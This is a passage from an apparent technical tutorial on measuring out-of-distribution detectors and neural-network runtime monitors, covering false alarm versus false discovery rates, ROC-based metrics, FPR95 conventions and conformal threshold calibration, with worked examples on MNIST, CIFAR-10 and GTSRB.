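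Their MNIST results for different monitored layers are more informative. They monitored layers 5 to 8, first one at a time and then together. The combined monitor flags an image if the votes in any layer fall below that layer's threshold.

| Watched layers | "FAR" | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 5 and 6 | 8.3% | 70.3% |

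Monitoring layer 6 as well as layer 5 lowered the "FAR" from 8.7% to 8.3%. If the thresholds stayed the same, this cannot be an ordinary false alarm rate. The combined monitor flags every ID image that layer 5 flags, plus any that layer 6 flags, so its false alarm rate must be at least 8.7%. But a false discovery rate can fall if the extra layer adds many detections and few false alarms.

The results for single layers support the same conclusion. If Hashemi and colleagues used the same quantile for each layer, every layer should flag about the same share of ID images. The four reported values range from 5.3% to 8.7%. If we treat them as false discovery rates and convert them to false alarm rates, assuming five known classes, we get 4.2%, 3.9%, 4.2% and 5.0%, which are much closer together. Assuming a different number of known classes would multiply all four by the same factor. The published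 numbers are probably false discovery rates, although both arguments fail if the thresholds or quantiles changed between rows.

Later papers from the same group use the ordinary meaning or avoid the term. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, adapted the monitor to networks that locate several objects in a street scene. They recall that the 2021 threshold was chosen manually to give false alarm rates similar to the box monitor's, but this doesn't show which quantity they had matched. They describe the trade-off between the two rates as catching more OOD images but also classifying more ID data as OOD.

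Their new threshold also controls the ordinary false alarm rate. They set aside 100 ID images for calibration and, for each new image, count how many of the 100 have at least as many neurons outside the usual range as the new image does. If the monitor flags a new image when that count is below 5, it should flag roughly 5% of ID images, however common OOD images are. Azeem and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, report the share of ID images that a monitor accepts and the share of each kind of OOD image that it flags. Subtracting the first share from 100% gives the false alarm rate without requiring the base rate.

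### Converting a published result

With layers 6, 7 and 8 together, Hashemi and colleagues report a detection rate of 79.5% and a "FAR" of 7.5% on MNIST. To find the ordinary false alarm rate under the assumption that 7.5% is a false discovery rate, we can solve the earlier formula for $F$:

$$F = D \cdot \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The middle fraction is $0.075/0.925$, or about 0.081, so the monitor raises about 8.1 false alarms for every 100 detections. Multiplying by the detection rate of 0.795 gives 0.064. The last fraction is the number of OOD images divided by the number of ID images. MNIST's ten digits are about equally common in the test set, so for $k$ known classes this fraction is roughly $(10-k)/k$, which is 4 for two known classes, 1 for five and 1/9 for nine.

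The table below gives the result for both readings of the published number.

| Known classes | False alarm rate, if 7.5% is a false discovery rate | False discovery rate, if 7.5% is a false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 46% |

Hashemi and colleagues do not state how many classes were known in this experiment, so the monitor could be flagging anywhere from 0.7% to 26% of familiar digits. The false alarm rate would be about 4.3% with six known classes, as in the example they use to explain their procedure, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5. Copying the 7.5% into a table of ordinary false alarm rates could understate the monitor's rate by a factor of more than three or overstate it by a factor of ten.

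### Comparing monitors at the same false discovery rate

Hashemi and colleagues compared the Gaussian monitor with the box monitor by first bringing their "FAR" values close together and then comparing their detection rates. This is a fair comparison if the values are ordinary false alarm rates, because both monitors then flag nearly the same share of familiar images. But if they are false discovery rates, the monitor that detects more must also raise more false alarms, because $F$ in the formula above is proportional to $D$ when the false discovery rate and the base rate are fixed.

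On a test with 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images, two monitors with the same false discovery rate of 7.5% can have different false alarm rates. If one detects 60% of the OOD images, it has 3,000 detections and about 243 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 4.9%. If the other detects 80%, it has 4,000 detections and about 324 false alarms, a rate of 6.5%. The second may still be the better monitor, because it makes 1,000 more detections with only about 81 more false alarms. But part of its advantage comes from flagging more images, and the first monitor might detect more than 60% if its threshold also allowed 324 false alarms.

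The problem is worst for monitors that do little better than guessing. In the same test, a monitor that flags a random 10% of images has a detection rate of 10%, and one that flags a random 90% has a detection rate of 90%. Both have a false discovery rate of 50%. The second would look far better in the comparison, although neither can distinguish the two kinds of image.

This may matter for CIFAR-10, where Hashemi and colleagues found the clearest advantage over the box monitor. The scale of their "FAR" plot runs from 20% to 90%, which happens to be the range of false discovery rates that random flagging would produce with two to nine known classes. If the plotted values are false discovery rates and follow that pattern, their monitor may detect more largely because it flags more images from both known and unknown classes.

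### When a wrong prediction counts as OOD

Henzinger and colleagues' paper on the box monitor plots true positives, false positives and false negatives as percentages of the whole test set, instead of using either of these definitions. True negatives are the remainder. In the Fashion-MNIST example, the false alarm rate is always 5%, but false alarms rise from 1% of all test images with two known classes to 4.5% with nine, while detections fall from 64% to 8%. A reader comparing the bars for different numbers of known classes could easily conclude that the monitor gets worse, when only the mix of images has changed.

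Henzinger and colleagues also define a correct flag differently from a standard OOD test. They count a flag as a true positive if the network's prediction was wrong, and as a false positive if the prediction was right. Images of novel classes always get a wrong label, so flagging one is a true positive under both definitions. The definitions differ on images of known classes that the network misclassifies. Flagging one of these is a false alarm in an OOD test, but Henzinger and colleagues count it as a true positive, and they count accepting it as a miss.

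For a network that is right 99% of the time, as on MNIST, the change is small. With nine known digits, it misclassifies about 90 of the 9,000 known images, and there are 1,000 novel images. On CIFAR-10, though, the test accuracy of their networks went as low as 71%. At that accuracy, a network with nine known classes would misclassify 2,610 known images. An ideal monitor under this rule would then flag 3,610 images, 72% of them from known classes.

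Suppose (with invented rates) that a monitor for this network flags 50% of novel images, 40% of misclassified known images and 20% of correctly classified ones. The same 2,822 flags then give very different results:

| | OOD images are the target | Wrong predictions are the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,544 of 3,610 (43%) |
| Wrong flags | 2,322 of 9,000 (26%) | 1,278 of 6,390 (20%) |
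| Share of flags that are wrong | 82% | 45% |

A user may well prefer the rule in the right-hand column, since a warning about a wrong label is useful whatever the cause. But the results cannot be used as OOD detection rates, even though Henzinger and colleagues describe a true positive as novelty detection. Their GTSRB results show that there can be enough mistakes on known classes to matter. The test for a network with 19 known signs contains fewer novel images than the test for one with 18, yet they report more wrong predictions for the 19-sign network, which they attribute to its lower accuracy.

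The percentages in the plots are not enough to separate the two kinds of wrong prediction. Hashemi and colleagues did not have to extract a false alarm rate from them, because they ran the box monitor themselves with its published settings. Others can do the same with the public code of Henzinger and colleagues, which includes the trained networks and a script that reruns the main experiments, but they would have to count the flags on known and novel classes separately.

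### Precision when a person labels the flagged images

*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) reports precision. As in the box monitor paper, a warning is correct if the true label differs from the network's prediction. A person supplies the correct label for each image that the monitor flags, and the network learns a new class once it has enough labelled examples.

Precision is a practical choice here because it requires labels only for the flagged images. To calculate a detection rate, someone would also have to check the accepted images for misses, which defeats the purpose of having a monitor. But precision alone doesn't measure how much the monitor misses. A monitor whose only alarm in a year was correct would have a precision of 100%, no matter how many images it missed.

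Lukina and colleagues started with half of each dataset's classes known. They compared their new monitor, which measures distances between neuron outputs, with three others. One of the three raised warnings at random, which makes the other results easier to interpret.

| Monitor | Precision on Fashion-MNIST | Precision on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Distance monitor | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Box monitor | 0.54 | 0.70 |
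| Softmax probability below 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Random warnings | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The box monitor's 0.54 on Fashion-MNIST was barely above the 0.50 of random warnings. On GTSRB, the distance monitor's 0.67 was the lowest of the three real monitors but still more than twice the random result. The comparison is rough because the networks did not all learn the same classes, so the monitors did not receive the same share of novel images. The network with the box monitor learned as many as 38 signs, compared with 25 for the network with the random monitor.

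Precision generally fell during these experiments. Lukina and colleagues expected this because the network learns the new classes from fewer examples and is less accurate on them. The changing base rate is probably another reason, since each class the network learns is no longer novel and fewer incoming images should trigger a warning. At a constant detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5%, going from five to nine known classes would lower precision from 94% to 64%, if we count only warnings about novel classes as correct.

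They also write that they prefer a low false-positive rate, "i.e., warnings raised by the monitor should be genuine". But the share of warnings that are genuine is the monitor's precision, which can be high even when the false-positive rate is high, if OOD images are common enough. In the MNIST conversion with two known classes, 92.5% of the warnings are genuine even though the monitor flags 26% of familiar digits.

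### When OOD inputs are rare

In most of these tests, between 10% and 80% of the images are OOD. A detector in use may encounter far fewer, and Lukina and colleagues leave the case of rare novel inputs to future work. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector still has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs:

- 1,000 are OOD, and the detector flags 800 of them.
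- 999,000 are ID, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.

Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms (1.6%) are genuine. On Fashion-MNIST with two known classes, 98.5% of alarms were genuine at the same two rates. If the inputs came from a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a driver or operator would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

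A higher detection rate would hardly raise the share of genuine alarms, because nearly all of the alarms come from the 999,000 familiar inputs. Even if the detector caught every OOD input, only 2% of its alarms would be genuine. In one example, Azeem and colleagues tuned monitors on MNIST to detect CIFAR-10 pictures while accepting at least 70% of digits. The Gaussian monitor accepted only about 70%, a false alarm rate of about 30%. If one input in 1,000 were OOD, about one alarm in 300 would be genuine at that false alarm rate, even with perfect detection.

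For half of the alarms to be genuine at a detection rate of 80%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. The four datasets are too small to confirm such a low rate with much certainty. In a test with 5,000 ID images, 0.08% is four false alarms, and the 95% interval from the formula above runs from almost 0 to 0.16%. Across that range, the share of genuine alarms would fall from almost all to a third. The formula is also a rough approximation for such small counts.

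## How the threshold trades detections against false alarms

Moving a detector's threshold changes its detection rate and its false alarm rate in the same direction. A stricter detector catches more OOD images and also flags more familiar ones. Suppose that a detector gives higher scores to more unusual images, and flags every image that scores above the threshold. (The highest softmax probability runs the other way, but a minus sign in front of it fixes that.) In a small invented test, it scores six ID and six OOD images:

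- ID: 0.5, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.7, 3.6
- OOD: 1.7, 2.4, 3.1, 3.9, 4.4, 5.0

| Threshold | OOD images flagged | Detection rate | ID images flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 3.8 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 2.2 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 1.6 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 0 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 6 of 6 | 100% |

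The two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold catches all six OOD images without flagging at least half of the ID images.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. With only twelve scores, the curve is a staircase that starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing. Lowering the threshold past an OOD score moves the curve up by one sixth, and lowering it past an ID score moves the curve right by one sixth. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up and then straight right, while random flagging gives a diagonal line on average.

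AUROC is the area under this curve. The staircase has six columns, one for each ID image, and their heights from left to right are 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6 sixths. That makes 30 of the 36 small squares in the plot, or an AUROC of 0.83. The height of a column is the number of OOD images that outscore its ID image. For instance, three OOD images score above 3.6, the highest ID score. The 30 squares are therefore the 30 pairs, out of 36, in which the OOD image has the higher score. In general,

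$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

which is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, if ties count as half.

Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms leaves it at 0.83. It also stays the same if a researcher calls ID images positive instead of OOD images and reverses the sign of the score. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within one kind of image.

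### An example with normal scores

With thousands of images, the staircase becomes a nearly smooth curve. Suppose that the scores of ID images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD images have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. We can call this detector A. At a threshold $t$, its two rates are

$$F = 1 - \Phi(t) \qquad D = 1 - \Phi(t-2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For a false alarm rate of 5%, $t$ has to be 1.645, and $D$ is then $1 - \Phi(-0.355)$, or 64%. Other thresholds give:

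| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.355 | 36% | 95% |

The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is also normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92. Even with an AUROC this high, a threshold that limits false alarms to 1% would miss nearly two thirds of the OOD images, and one that catches 95% of them would raise false alarms on more than a third of the ID images.

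### The best possible detector

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which test has the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate. Let $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ be the probability densities of the two kinds of image. Among all detectors with a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, none detects more than the one that flags an image $x$ when

$$\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} > k$$

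with $k$ chosen to make the false alarm rate exactly $\alpha$. (If many images have a ratio of exactly $k$, the detector may have to flag some of them at random.) It helps to think of $\alpha$ as a budget. Flagging any region of images uses up some of the budget and gains some detections, and the ratio is the gain per unit spent. The best detector spends its budget where the ratio is highest.

The theorem can't be applied directly because nobody knows $p_{\text{OOD}}$. A researcher can estimate the ratio for one set of OOD images, but the resulting detector is the best for that set and may be poor on others. Another option is to assume that OOD images are spread evenly over all possible images. The ratio then depends only on $p_{\text{ID}}$, so the rule is to flag images with a low likelihood. This rule accepted digits when the model had been trained on clothes. The likelihood ratio of Ren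 and colleagues in effect uses their background model as a different guess for $p_{\text{OOD}}$.

Even the idea that higher scores are stronger evidence depends on the OOD distribution. For detector A, the ratio of the two score densities is $e^{2s-2}$, which always rises with the score $s$, so a single threshold makes the best use of that score. Now take a detector B, whose ID scores are the same but whose OOD scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The ratio is

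$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{3s^2+6s-9}{8}\right)$$

The evidence that an image is OOD is weakest at $s = -1$ and grows on both sides, so a score of −4 is as strong a sign of an OOD image as a score of 2. The best rule would therefore use two thresholds and flag extremely low scores as well as high ones. The gain would be tiny here, since only about 2 in 10,000 OOD images score below −4.

### The two readings of FPR95

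Many papers report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR95), which is one point on the ROC curve. The meaning of FPR95 depends on which images count as positive.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced ODIN, treats ID images as the positive class. A true positive rate of 95% therefore means that the detector accepts 95% of ID images and raises false alarms on the other 5%. False positives are OOD images that the detector accepts, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images it misses at that threshold. In the paper's best-known result, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on patches from Tiny ImageNet. This means that the detection rate at 5% false alarms rose from 65.3% to 95.7%. The same improvement looks much smaller in AUROC, which rose from 95.3% to 99.1%.

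If OOD images are positive, FPR95 is instead the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. For detector A, the two readings happen to agree. It misses 36% of OOD images at 5% false alarms, and has 36% false alarms at 95% detection, because its two score distributions have the same shape and width. Detector B's do not:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD scores (mean, standard deviation) | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
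| FPR95 with ID positive (misses at 5% false alarms) | 36% | 25% |
| FPR95 with OOD positive (false alarms at 95% detection) | 36% | 61% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 63% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 |

B is better than A on the first reading and much worse on the second. Its OOD scores are so spread out that 5% of them fall below −0.29, which is lower than the average ID score. To catch 95% of OOD images, B therefore has to flag more than half of the ID images. Converting one reading into the other requires the rest of the ROC curve.

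Both readings of FPR95 are in use. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, following the general machine learning convention for anomalies, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate. The same is true of PyTorch-OOD, a library of detectors and tests that Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier describe in *PyTorch-OOD*. Its code, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, labels OOD images 1 and looks up the false positive rate at the first threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. However, the library's documentation refers readers to the ODIN paper for an explanation of FPR95, and that paper defines it the other way round, with ID images as positive. Another Python library, detectors, follows ODIN in labelling ID images 1. The ODIN reading also appears in recent work such as *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*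 (2025), a paper on arc welding.

The ODIN reading is closer to how a detector works in practice, because its threshold depends only on ID images. That threshold is 1.645 for both A and B. The other reading uses the OOD test images to set the threshold, so it needs a different one for each OOD set, 0.355 for A and −0.29 for B. An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will appear can't choose a threshold that way.

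### AUPR, partial AUROC and AUTC

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Half of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers false alarm rates above 50%. Detector B catches far more OOD images than detector A at low false alarm rates, but its AUROC is slightly lower because A catches more at high ones.

**AUPR** is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With OOD images as positive, recall is the detection rate. Raising the threshold never increases recall, and it sometimes lowers precision, although Kirchheim and colleagues say that a higher threshold lowers recall and raises precision. In the twelve-image test, raising the threshold from 3.0 to 3.3 removes one correct flag and no false ones, so precision falls from 80% to 75%.

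Like precision, AUPR depends on the base rate. One common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the score of each OOD image, which gives 0.86 for the twelve images. If the test had ten times as many ID images with the same spread of scores, this AUPR would fall to 0.61, while the AUROC would stay at 0.83. AUPR can also be calculated with ID images as the positive class, and the same change would raise that version from 0.86 to 0.98. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the mix of ID and OOD images and which class is positive.

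The two versions can rank detectors differently. In one of the ODIN paper's tests, on a second CIFAR-10 network and the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN scored higher than plain softmax on the OOD version (93.6% against 89.9%) but lower on the ID version (89.0% against 89.7%). The resizing artefacts don't explain this difference, because both versions use the same scores on the same images.

**Partial AUROC** uses only the part of the ROC curve that a user cares about, such as false alarm rates up to 5%. Dividing the area by 0.05 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is about 48% for A and 68% for B. This shows B's advantage clearly, but it ignores higher false alarm rates, and results from papers that use different limits can't be compared. It also depends on few ID images. If the test set has 1,000, only the 50 with the highest scores affect the result.

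Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed **AUTC**, the area under the threshold curve, in 2023 to reward detectors whose ID and OOD scores lie far apart, which should make the exact choice of threshold less critical. PyTorch-OOD first rescales all test scores to between 0 and 1. It then plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves, so a lower AUTC is better.

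For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false alarm curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the mean OOD score. This simplifies the whole measure to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

where the bars denote means of the rescaled scores. AUTC is thus just the gap between two averages, and it hides how much the scores overlap. It is also sensitive to extreme values, because they set the scale. The twelve images have an AUTC of 0.33. Changing the highest OOD score from 5.0 to 50 squeezes all the others together and worsens it to 0.41, even though the detector ranks the images exactly as before and the changed image has become easier to catch.

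### Setting the threshold with familiar images alone

All of these measures need OOD images, but an engineer setting a threshold for actual use may have only ID images. These are enough to control the false alarm rate. The simplest method is to score a calibration set of ID images that neither the network nor the detector has trained on, and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores. With 1,000 calibration images and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is roughly the 50th highest score. Monitors that don't compute a score often have a setting that serves the same purpose, such as how far to enlarge the boxes of a box monitor.

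The calibration set is a sample, so the actual false alarm rate will differ a little from the target. For a 5% target and 1,000 images, the standard error (the square root in the earlier formula for confidence intervals) is about 0.7 percentage points, so the actual rate should be between about 3.6% and 6.4% in 19 cases out of 20. The standard error is about 2.2 points with 100 images, as in the 2022 monitor of Hashemi and colleagues, and 0.2 points with 10,000.

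### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction turns the quantile method into one with an exact guarantee. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply it to OOD detection, building on a method for outlier tests by Bates and colleagues. They treat detection as a test of the hypothesis that the image is ID. Each new image $x$ gets a p-value from the scores $s$ of the $n$ calibration images:

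$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, which would give the most unusual images the highest p-values. This must be a mistake, because the paper's definition of the false positive rate agrees with the version here.) The detector flags the image if $p(x) \le \alpha$.

This works because, if 999 calibration images and one new ID image all come from the same source, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags the new image only if its score is among the top 50, which happens with a probability of exactly 5%, or slightly less if there are ties. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%. This argument holds for any score and any distribution of images, but the detector needs enough calibration images because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ of them is $1/(n+1)$.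 A 5% target needs at least 19 images, and the 0.08% target from the example with rare OOD inputs needs at least 1,249.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that one might have drawn. For a particular set, the false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

$$F \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

For 999 images and 5%, its standard deviation is again 0.7 points. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 additional house-number images from SVHN. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a 10% threshold with each, and measured the false alarm rate on all the other images. The 53 results closely matched the predicted distribution. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on controlling machines, reports a rate of 4.4% with the calibration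 set it used, against a target of 4%.

A user who has only one calibration set may prefer a limit on the false alarm rate that holds with high probability. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to find a lower p-value cut-off that keeps this rate at or below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 999 calibration images, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the cut-off drops from 5% to 4.1%. For detector A, that would lower the detection rate from 64% to about 60%.

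Novello and colleagues also use this idea to correct published results. They replace the measured false alarm rate at each threshold with an upper bound, chosen so that all the bounds hold together with 99% probability, and recalculate the AUROC. On OpenOOD's near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 87.68% to 86.56% for the highest softmax probability, and from 90.70% to 89.69% for a nearest-neighbour detector, the best of the 18. They point out that new methods are often reported as the best by a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction. But the correction is nearly the same for every detector, and in this test it left the order of all 18 unchanged, so it makes the individual values more cautious but doesn't help much in deciding which of two close detectors is better. It also covers only the ID data, so the choice of OOD images matters as much as before.

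### What the guarantee requires and what it leaves out

The ranking argument requires the calibration images and the new ID image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one distribution meet this condition. A random half of the MNIST test set is exchangeable with the other half, so the guarantee should hold in most benchmark experiments.

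The condition fails easily in use. If an engineer calibrated a detector on GTSRB's daytime images and used it on snowy roads at night, known signs would probably get higher scores, and the false alarm rate could be far above 5%.

The tracks in GTSRB cause a second problem. A calibration set of 300 whole tracks contains 9,000 images. If these were independent, the standard error for a 5% target would be 0.2 points. But if the detector nearly always gives the same result for all 30 frames of a sign, the standard error is about 1.3 points, as it would be with only 300 independent images. Measurements in robotics also come in sequences. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) assumes exchangeability between whole sequences instead of single measurements, which would also suit GTSRB. The 2024 paper on controlling machines moves one random measurement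 from each training sequence into the calibration set, which wouldn't suit GTSRB because all frames of one sign have to stay together.

Stray OOD images in the calibration set have the opposite effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why the standard method then becomes too cautious. If 30 of 1,000 calibration images were OOD and all had very high scores, the 50 highest scores would include only 20 from the 970 ID images. The false alarm rate would then be about 2% instead of 5%, and detector A's detection rate would fall from 64% to 48%.

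The guarantee covers only ID inputs, a limit acknowledged in the robotics paper on safety filters. With the same calibration, a detector that gave every image a random score would also have a false alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of OOD images. Conformal calibration sets the false alarm rate, which is the horizontal position on the ROC curve. The detection rate at that position depends on the score and on the OOD images, so measuring it requires OOD images.

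### Limiting the share of false alarms in a batch

If a detector processes many images at once, conformal p-values can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged images that are false alarms, averaged over many batches. Statisticians call the share in a single batch the false discovery proportion. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of the $m$ images in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. The cut-off adapts to the batch, so the user doesn't need to know the base rate. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate below $\alpha$ with conformal p-values from any score.

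This is demanding when OOD inputs are rare. Flagging only the 10 OOD images in a batch of 10,000 with a target of 10% would require all ten p-values to be at most 0.0001. P-values that small require at least 9,999 calibration images, and the ten OOD images would have to outscore every calibration image.

Two papers extend the method. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the false discovery proportion itself that hold for all cut-offs at once, so a user can choose a cut-off after seeing the results. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) gives each image its own weight, so the cut-off is looser for some images than for others. Both still rely on assumptions such as exchangeability, and both need a score that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images.

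## How the box monitor and the Gaussian monitor were tested on the four datasets

A short series of papers made MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB a common test set for runtime monitors. Henzinger and colleagues tested the box monitor on all four in 2019. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues copied their networks and choice of known classes to compare the Gaussian monitor with the box monitor. Lukina and colleagues used the four datasets and a fifth to test a monitor that measures distances.

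### How the box monitor works

The box monitor reads the outputs of neurons in one or more layers near the end of the network, called the watched layers. Henzinger and colleagues assume that these outputs are similar for images of the same class and differ between classes. They build the monitor for a layer in three steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the layer's outputs for each image that the network classifies correctly.
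2. Sort the recorded outputs of each class into clusters.
3. Draw the smallest possible box around each cluster by storing the lowest and highest output of every neuron.

Leaving out misclassified images in step 1 seemed to reduce the number of misses. For step 2 they use k-means, an algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters to reduce their distances from the cluster centres. Because $k$ has to be set in advance, they start with one cluster per class and add more until the sum of squared distances falls by less than a chosen fraction $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ gives more and smaller boxes. Clustering matters because the outputs of one class often lie in several separate regions. A single box would also cover the gaps between them, so the monitor would accept any output in a gap.

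The network first picks a class for the new image. The monitor checks whether the watched outputs lie inside any box of that class, and flags the image if they don't. For example, if the network labels a handbag a pullover and the outputs lie outside every pullover box, the monitor flags the image even if the outputs lie inside a T-shirt box. If the monitor watches several layers, each layer has its own boxes, and the monitor accepts an image only if it passes in every layer.

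The presentation slides of Henzinger and colleagues work through a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\,-0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2) \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\,0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2)$$

The network then computes $1.1n_1 + 0.2n_2$ for class A and $0.1n_1 + 0.8n_2$ for class B, and picks the larger. Class A has four training inputs:

| Training input | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
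| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With one cluster, the box for class A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for class B, built from five other inputs, runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second.

A new input (0.3, 0.7) gives neuron outputs of 0.50 and 0.51. The network picks class A, and the monitor accepts the input because the point is on the edge of the box. Another input, (0.2, 0.3), gives 0.20 and 0.24. The network again picks class A, by 0.268 to 0.212, but the monitor flags the input because the point is outside the box.

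### The networks and the known classes

Henzinger and colleagues took both network designs from earlier work by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka. The design for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has two convolutional layers followed by four fully connected hidden layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons. The design for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB also has two convolutional layers but only two fully connected hidden layers, of 240 and 84 neurons.

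The tests used a separate network for each number of known classes $k$, trained on the first $k$ classes in the dataset's own order. For the ten-class datasets, $k$ ran from 2 to 9. The reported GTSRB results go up to only 20 known signs out of 43, so at least 23 signs were always novel. Each monitored network processed the complete test set. Tests with other class orders showed no significant effect on the monitor's performance.

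Some settings differed between the datasets:

| Dataset | Training epochs | Watched layers | Watched neurons | Clustering threshold $\tau$ | Box enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | last four | 283 | 0.07 | none |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | last five | 602 | 0.07 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | last four | 826 | 0.07 | none |
| GTSRB | 10 | last hidden layer | 84 | 0.3 | 10% |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The neuron counts come from slides by Henzinger and colleagues and apparently include the output layer in the first three rows. On MNIST, for example, the last three hidden layers have 280 neurons, and the other three neurons counted would be the outputs of a network with three known classes.

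### Why GTSRB needed looser boxes

Henzinger and colleagues explain the GTSRB settings by noting that, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes had not grown large enough to cover most new images of known signs. A higher $\tau$ gives fewer and larger boxes, and the 10% enlargement adds a margin.

A short calculation shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that a box encloses $m$ training images, and that a new image of the same class is exchangeable with them. At any one neuron, the new image then has the lowest or highest output of all with a probability of at most $2/(m+1)$. With $d$ watched neurons,

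$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2d}{m+1}$$

With one box per class and no enlargement, this limit is about 9% for MNIST, 20% for Fashion-MNIST, 33% for CIFAR-10 and 19% for GTSRB. The actual rate should be lower if the neurons are correlated, because an image that is extreme at one neuron is then often extreme at others. Clustering raises the limit because each box encloses fewer images. Dividing each GTSRB class into three equal clusters would raise it from 19% to 56%. Also monitoring the 240-neuron layer, with one box per class, would raise it to 72%.

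The network has already learned from the training images, so new images are also not quite exchangeable with them. The difference is probably largest on CIFAR-10, which had the widest gap between training and test accuracy.

The special settings for GTSRB therefore all lower the false alarm rate, as does monitoring only one layer. Looser boxes also make the monitor miss more novel signs. Differences between the results on GTSRB and those on the other three datasets are partly due to these settings.

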